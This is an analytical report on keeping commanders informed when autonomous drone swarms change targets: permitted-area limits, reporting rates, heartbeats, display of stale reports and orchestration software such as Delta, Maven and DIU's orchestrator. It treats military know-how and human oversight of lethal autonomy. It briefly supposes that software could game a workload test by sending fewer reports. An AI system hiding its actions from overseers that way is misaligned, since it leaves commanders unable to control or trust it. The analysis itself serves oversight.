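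Bolen acknowledges that his zones would need approval at national level and, near civilians or friendly troops, better ways to tell friend from foe. He cites Azerbaijan's use of such zones against Armenia in 2020 as a precedent, but he also writes that satellites, reconnaissance drones and small ground teams identified the targets there. The precedent therefore supports using the zones more than it supports letting drones choose what to attack inside them.

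Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, published seven principles through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The fifth allows a weapon to complete an attack on its own within set limits, including limits on area and time. The fourth requires whoever authorises the attack to know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Together, these principles support setting a boundary, because a commander cannot judge an area of unlimited size. But neither Work nor Directive 3000.09 suggests sizes or durations. The seventh principle requires commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended, but a swarm that is not transmitting will not provide that evidence.

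Crewed air forces have tried something similar. Butler, Dee and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Command, De-Centralized Execution* that squadrons can keep fighting after they lose contact if commanders assign them areas and a clear purpose early. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American air commander gave a wing based in Turkey its own area and let it operate there fairly freely. One of the war's planners advised that if several wings had to share an area, the one that knew it best should lead. The same rule would help with swarms, because two swarms in one area could attack the same truck if they had no information about each other. The comparison is limited, though, because the wing's commander understood what the campaign was for and his superior could still redirect him.

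### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

One objection is that a swarm confined to a small square loses most of the value of retargeting. A square around the northern column would have kept the drones away from the patrol, but also from the better target in the south. The drones might not even have been able to attack the northern column, because a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the middle of the square would leave it in 90 seconds. To follow the truck wherever it might go for ten minutes, the drones would need a circle of about 140 square kilometres.

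The Pentagon faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when it developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could search about 160 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers and destroy any that matched its target library. The weapon had to search a large area to be useful because the launchers moved around. Work writes that the tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let people supervise the weapon, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

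Defenders of limits reply that the limits can vary with the setting. Work's sixth principle makes human supervision depend partly on the area and time involved. His reason is that one American bomb releases 40 submunitions that each pick a vehicle within seconds, and nobody could find 40 operators to approve their targets. Limits can also compensate for one another. A commander might let drones operate over 160 square kilometres of empty desert for twenty minutes if they may attack only launchers, but in a town might confine them to a few streets and require human approval for each attack.

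The limits could also depend on whether the drones are in contact. Hellander favours central coordination while the network is working and "clearly bounded local capability when it is not". In the invented case, planners could let the drones use both roads while they are in contact and only the northern one once contact is lost. If both the drones and the officer recognise the loss, the officer could release the patrol down the southern road after a short wait. But the drones would have to ignore the southern column whenever the enemy was jamming them, which is when supporters of autonomy most want them to adapt.

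Varying the limits therefore reduces the drawbacks of control without removing them. The case for doing so is strongest at sea or far ahead of friendly troops, where giving the swarm a large area inconveniences hardly anyone on the commander's own side. It is weakest on a crowded front, where the brigade's own patrols and supply trucks need the same ground.

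## What a swarm should report, when and to whom

Drones can change targets many times without leaving their permitted area, and some of those changes will matter to people outside the swarm. American doctrine has rules for reporting events to a shared picture. These rules are designed for events a person saw or decisions a person made, so only some of them suit a swarm.

### What the existing instructions cover

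The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave most of the detail to commanders. In their 2012 instruction on tactical pictures, they tell commanders to set standing requirements for reporting events, add others for particular situations, and tailor the criteria if needed. A task force commander could therefore order reports of target changes without waiting for new doctrine.

The only exact time limits in the instruction are in its sample message, which headquarters would adapt. The sample sets updates every three minutes for aircraft tracks and every 15 minutes for ship tracks. The software deletes an aircraft track after an hour, apparently counted from its last update, and a ship track after a day. Under those settings, a drone with 20 minutes of power that stopped reporting just after launch would stay on the map for about 40 minutes after its battery ran out. The sample also includes hourly situation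 reports over a chat channel, and a whole swarm mission could start and finish between two reports.

American units have a faster channel for serious incidents. Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, a guide to Marine Corps staff tasks, describes an exercise that tests whether an urgent report passes through the reporting chain within 20 minutes. That may be fast enough for reporting a crash to Washington, but a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in that time.

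The rules fit less well when a machine makes the decision. A platoon leader who switches targets knows roughly who else is nearby and can judge whether headquarters would want to hear about it, while a drone's software reports only what somebody programmed it to report. The data network officer, who settles conflicts between reports, can telephone a component's staff and ask what they saw, but may have no way to question a drone out of contact. Staff would probably draw the planned target as an overlay, and the sample message makes overlays the responsibility of "all participants", which leaves it unclear who should redraw the line when the drones turn south.

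The warning that manual input can overload reporting cells applies only partly to swarms, because drones can send reports automatically but people still have to read them. The instruction allows manual entries to be limited to the "most operationally significant items". If commanders want the same limit on swarm reports, a programmer has to turn that phrase into a test that software can apply.

### Forty-eight messages a minute or one every four minutes

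Nobody appears to have published reporting rates for swarms that retarget, so the counts in this table are inferences from the earlier example of 24 drones, each changing target every five minutes on average.

| Reporting scheme | Messages from the swarm | What silence could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone sends its status every 30 seconds | 48 a minute | The link has failed, or the drones have stopped transmitting |
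| Each drone reports every change of target | About 5 a minute | Either of those, or no drone has changed target |
| Drones report only the 5 per cent of changes that matter most | About one every 4 minutes | Any of those, or the drones have made only minor changes |

About nine in ten regular status messages repeat a target that headquarters already has. Over a perfect link, about one of the 24 displayed targets is out of date at any moment, because a drone that switches targets waits 15 seconds on average before its next report.

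Repetition helps when the link is poor. Suppose jamming destroys half of all messages at random. With regular status messages, a later message soon replaces a lost one, and about 3 of the 24 displayed targets are wrong at any moment. If the drones report only changes, a lost message leaves the old target on the display until that drone switches again and gets a report through. After twenty minutes, about 12 of the 24 would be wrong.

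Drones could instead repeat each report of a change until headquarters acknowledges it. When half the reports are lost, each needs two attempts on average, so the swarm sends about ten a minute, still far fewer than 48. This method works only if the acknowledgements reach the drones.

Reports of changes may also arrive in bursts. If all 24 drones turn towards a new column together, they send 24 reports at once. One drone could report for the whole group, but it would have to list the drones that had confirmed the change. In the earlier example, drone C flew behind a ridge and missed the group's decision, so a report for the whole swarm would have been wrong about C.

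Reporting by exception, in which drones report only changes that meet stated criteria, produces the fewest messages and deliberately leaves most changes unreported. If the display still had a line from each drone to its target, about 10 of the 24 lines would be wrong after three minutes, even over a perfect link, compared with 11 if the drones sent no reports at all. A headquarters using this scheme should probably remove the individual lines and show the whole area in which the drones may attack. In their 2008 instruction on the COP, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want recipients to understand the effects of filtering, and this scheme filters out 95 per cent of the swarm's changes.

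The hardest part is choosing the 5 per cent. A rule to report any change that endangers friendly troops would have failed in the invented case, because the patrol had not yet set out when the drones turned south. Criteria work better if drones can check them without knowing anyone else's plans. For example, a drone could report any new target more than a kilometre from its old one, or any type of target that no person has approved. The turn towards a column six kilometres away would have met the first test. An enemy could still use decoys to trigger many such reports.

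### Telling a quiet swarm from a dead link

Long silences are normal under exception reporting. If important changes occur at random, once every 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, then even when everything works there is a 38 per cent chance of hearing nothing for four minutes and a 9 per cent chance of hearing nothing for ten.

Suppose an officer initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the link has failed. After four minutes of silence, the chance becomes:

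0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.4

So the officer still thinks the link is more likely to be working than not. If the swarm normally sent 48 messages a minute, four minutes of silence would almost certainly mean that the drones had stopped transmitting or that nothing was getting through.

A regular "still connected" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, removes much of this ambiguity. If every drone sent one every 30 seconds, the total would go back up to 48 messages a minute, although each could be very short. One drone could instead send a signal for the group twice a minute, for a total of about 2.2 messages a minute including the exceptions. That signal should include the number of drones the sender can hear, because otherwise the sender could be the only drone still flying and headquarters would not know.

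Staff also need a rule for how many missed signals should raise an alarm. If ordinary interference destroys one signal in ten, sounding the alarm after a single miss would cause a false alarm about every five minutes, and people would soon ignore it. Waiting for three misses in a row cuts false alarms to about one every nine hours, if losses are independent. But a real failure may then go unnoticed for 90 seconds, in which a drone can fly 2.25 kilometres.

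A heartbeat shows only that a radio is working. The report of the turn south could still have gone missing between two heartbeats that arrived on time. Numbering each change of target would reveal the missing report. If headquarters has received change number 7 from drone B and the next heartbeat includes the number 9 for B, staff know that B has changed target twice since the last report they received. They then know not to trust the target they have on record for B, even though they don't know the new one. The numbers add a few bytes to the signal, and computer networks have long used similar ones to detect missing messages.

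### What a useful report contains

The table uses the earlier example in which drone A spots a rocket launcher in a wood and drone B leaves its truck to attack the launcher. The times and figures are invented.

| Item | Example | What staff might get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old target | Second truck on the northern road | They assume the truck still has an attacker |
| New target | Possible rocket launcher, with a grid reference | They let people move into the wood |
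| Reason | Higher priority than the truck | They assume that B has already destroyed the truck |
| Confidence | 80 per cent for the type, and within 10 metres for the position | They treat a guess as a confirmed sighting |
| Time observed | 14:06:10 | They mistake an old sighting for a new one |
| Time sent | 14:09:40 | They blame the network for a delay on the drone |

No instruction or named author appears to require this list for a change of target. Under existing doctrine, headquarters could add the new target to the picture as an amplifying note. Of the items on the list, the reason for the change has the most official support, though as an aim rather than a rule. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, announced a competition for software to direct groups of uncrewed vehicles. DIU (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who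 then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, as saying that humans must always understand "what the system is doing and why".

Including both times matters most when a drone stores a report during jamming. The report in the table left B three and a half minutes after A saw the launcher. If it carried only the time of sending and reached headquarters a second later, it would appear to be one second old.

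The report should also identify which drone saw the target, since staff might otherwise count A's sighting twice if both drones report it. It should state whether a person chose the target, which can be hard to establish even for a publicised test. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a Pentagon video of four drones attacking three mock tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told the reporter that a human operator had designated the targets.

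A confidence figure is useful only if somebody has tested it. Of the objects the software labels as launchers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should turn out to be launchers. If only half do, the figure is worse than none, because an officer may rely on it when deciding what to approve.

The whole report could fit in 30 bytes if the swarm and headquarters agreed on codes beforehand. A weak link carrying 1,000 bits per second would send it in about a quarter of a second, while a small photograph of 20 kilobytes would take 2 minutes 40 seconds. A drone could therefore send the report first and the photograph only if somebody asks for it. The photograph would give staff a chance to recognise the pipes on a farm trailer.

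Agreeing on codes is hard when armed forces buy drones from many companies. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) propose that the Pentagon adopt one standard layer for messages and tasking, with companies free to compete above and below it. They compare this to USB, which let devices from different makers use the same socket. Both work for companies that sell autonomy to the military, which they disclose. They don't specify a message for a change of target, but one would fit into the layer they propose. Without a standard message, one company's "target changed" might mean that a drone has switched targets, while another's might mean only that it has found a better one.

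### Who should receive it first

In the invented case, the patrol needs the news most urgently but needs very little detail. Traditional reporting routes would be too slow for it. Paul Santry, of Britain's Dstl, writes in slides on tactical networks that reports have historically gone up through headquarters, across and then down, not directly between neighbours. If three headquarters each took a minute to pass on the drones' report, a drone could fly 4.5 kilometres before the patrol heard anything.

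It would be better to send a short warning to every unit near the new target when the full report goes to headquarters. The warning could contain only "keep off the southern road until 14:20". An enemy who captured a radio would learn less from that than from the target's exact position, and allies on a less secret network could receive it too.

People higher up need fewer reports. The swarm's operator probably needs every change, the operations officer needs those that affect other units, and the commander needs those that bear on a decision. American doctrine calls the last category commander's critical information requirements. Sheen (2020), in *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander’s Critical Information Requirements*, summarises Joint Staff advice to keep these separate from "wake-up criteria", the events for which staff should wake the commander. Many such events are tactical and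 can draw the commander's attention away from larger decisions. Staff should wake the commander if the drones leave the northern column and it can now reach the brigade's bridge, but not if a drone switches from one truck to another.

A regional headquarters would rarely need any of this, but the 2008 instruction lets it follow "special interest tracks" of any size when they are key to an operation or may involve the defence secretary. A swarm that turned towards a border or an embassy would probably qualify, although the instruction gives no such example.

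### Age and doubt on the screen

A display could print the time since the observation beside each target line, such as "4 min" next to the line pointing north. The software could also change the line's appearance as the observation ages. In the 24-drone example, the chance that a particular drone still has the same target falls to 90 per cent after 32 seconds and to 50 per cent after about three and a half minutes. The line might be solid for the first 32 seconds, dashed until about three and a half minutes, and absent after that, leaving only the permitted area.

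Those thresholds depend on how often the drones switch targets. If they switch once a minute instead of once every five minutes, the thresholds fall to 6 and 42 seconds. Headquarters can measure a report's age exactly but can only guess the switching rate. The screen should therefore show the age even if the software also estimates the chance of error, because "72 per cent" on its own would hide the fact that the estimate depends on a guess.

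The display should mark doubt about a target's identity separately from the age of the report. If a drone identified a launcher two seconds ago with 55 per cent confidence, the report is recent but the identification is doubtful. A bridge that a person confirmed an hour ago is almost certainly a bridge, though the report is old. If the software faded both symbols in the same way, the officer could not tell that the launcher needed a clearer look and the bridge a more recent one.

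These marks could disappear when one headquarters forwards its picture to another. In the 2008 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let each site tailor its symbols but want a standard set for all communications about tracks. If staff at the task force make old lines fade on their screens, the theatre headquarters may receive the ordinary, unfaded symbol. The observation time and confidence therefore have to be sent as data, so that every display can generate the marks itself.

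The closest thing to an official requirement is DIU's guidance to companies in its competition, which covers their prototypes but not displays in service. According to Breaking Defense, the software must give operators a realistic view of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". A line on the display that stayed bright and solid after four minutes of jamming would arguably not meet that standard.

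### Catching up after the link returns

After ten minutes of silence, the 24 drones will have made about 48 target changes. If they all transmit their full history as soon as the jamming stops, they may clog the link and delay the only urgent items.

The first message should probably go from headquarters to the drones, because orders may also have changed. If refugees have started down the southern road, the drones need to know the new limit before they report what they have done. They should then send their current targets, any attacks they have made and, last, the targets they abandoned. According to ExecutiveGov, DIU is looking for a tool to broadcast updated commands one way to a mixed swarm, which could help with the first step. Drones could receive such a broadcast without replying, but then headquarters would not know which of them had received it.

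The software also has to handle reports that arrive out of order. Suppose drone B switched to the launcher at 14:06 and to a bridge at 14:09, but the second report arrives first. If the display shows whichever report came in last, it will show the launcher as B's target. If B numbers its changes, the software can ignore any report with a lower number than the one it already has.

Numbers from one drone are not enough to resolve a conflict between two drones' records. If B and C both attacked the launcher because they had lost contact with each other, both records are true and the software should keep both. Their times can be compared only if their clocks agree, which is one reason the sample message in the 2012 instruction names a main and a backup time server. If C's clock is 90 seconds slow, its attack could appear to come before the sighting that caused it.

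Late reports should correct the record without erasing what the screen showed earlier. An investigator who wants to know why the officer released the patrol needs the wrong line as well as the right one. Some records will never arrive, because the enemy will have destroyed the drones that held them. If each drone copies its changes to two others, and the enemy then destroys 8 of the 24 at random, the chance of losing all three copies of a record is about 3 per cent. A drone can make these copies only while it can reach the others.

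### Transmitting gives away position

Some soldiers would object that if a drone reports its new target, it may never reach it. An enemy can locate the drone by its radio transmissions, then shoot it down or move the target. Small strike teams on the ground have a similar problem. NSIN (2025), a Pentagon network for working with outside innovators, says in a problem statement for industry that the systems these teams use depend on bandwidth and often have "high electromagnetic signatures".

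The objection is much stronger against some reporting schemes than others. If each message lasts a quarter of a second, a swarm that sends 48 a minute transmits for 12 seconds of every minute, while one that sends exception reports and a group heartbeat transmits for about half a second. Drones could also vary the interval between heartbeats so that the enemy cannot predict them, or send their reports through a relay drone some distance away. Most swarms already transmit because their members have to coordinate, but those links can be short and weak, while a report to headquarters may have to travel much further.

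Before launch, planners could instead agree on a period of silence. For example, the drones might transmit nothing from 14:00 to 14:10, and staff would treat the whole permitted area as dangerous until the drones reported again. Headquarters would expect the silence and not have to interpret it. If nothing arrived by 14:11, staff would know something was wrong, but not what it was.

A swarm's radio silence is easiest to justify in the last minute or two before an attack, when a message to headquarters could also alert the target. It is harder to justify after the explosion, because the enemy already knows the drones are there and headquarters needs to know what they hit. It is hardest to justify on a crowded front, where silence may endanger a friendly patrol more than a quarter-second message would endanger the drones.

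### The software that would carry the reports

Orchestration software assigns tasks to many uncrewed vehicles, keeps them apart and gathers their reports, so it is the natural place for these rules. None of the programmes described here appears to have published rules for when a swarm must report a change of target, though they may have classified or internal ones.

Ukraine's Delta has seen the most use in combat. According to CSIS, volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as front-line units asked for more. It now helps keep drones apart, identify friendly forces, stream video and exchange secure messages. It combines information from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through a chatbot. If Delta received a report that a drone had turned south, staff could in principle compare it with several independent sources.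 The CSIS account doesn't specify whether drones or their crews must report such a turn.

Maven Smart System, the American counterpart that gets the most attention, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. CSIS regards it as effectively the backbone of the effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons. But CSIS describes its product as a common intelligence picture, built for intelligence and targeting, rather than an operational picture for planning missions and directing thousands of drones. If so, Maven might well show the southern column without showing that friendly drones are about to attack it. Manufacturers also supply their own control software, such as Anduril's Lattice, so two swarms in the same valley could report to separate screens.

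DIU's competition, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to put mixed groups of vehicles under one operator, who could give orders in plain English. Breaking Defense quotes a sample order for vehicles to wait and save their batteries unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". The order doesn't require the vehicles to tell anyone when they stop waiting. A commander might expect a human crew to do that without being asked, but in software somebody has to make it the default.

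That default will matter more in the competition's later phases, which The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* says extend to acquiring and engaging targets. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators were testing entries live and judging, among other things, whether they reduced operators' workload. The software is also supposed to keep operators aware of what the vehicles are doing. These aims can conflict, because a company could reduce workload simply by having its software send fewer reports. A fair test would change some targets mid-mission and then ask the operators what each vehicle was attacking. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, and they may show whether anyone ran such a test.

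In the Navy's most recent test, in September 2026, its planners used a feature called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning to send a mission plan to an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, which then carried it out (Ceder, 2026). A retargeting report would require the aircraft to change the plan and send the new one back to the planners. Ceder does not describe the aircraft doing either.

### Who could make reporting compulsory

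The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could in time impose one set of rules on all the services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare for the command, and the project's leaders intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, Vincent reports. The National Law Review notes that the president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress, and that the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Some of the procurement powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

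The office behind the project is tasked with, among other things, coordinating requirements with the services and designing a faster way to test and buy autonomous systems. It could make a standard retargeting report a condition of purchase long before the command exists, although its published tasks don't mention one. Requiring the report at purchase would cost less than changing the software of thousands of drones already in service.

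The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with authority over operational testing. The final defence bill may not include the provision. If it does, the command could reject a swarm that hit every target in a trial but left the wrong targets on headquarters' display.
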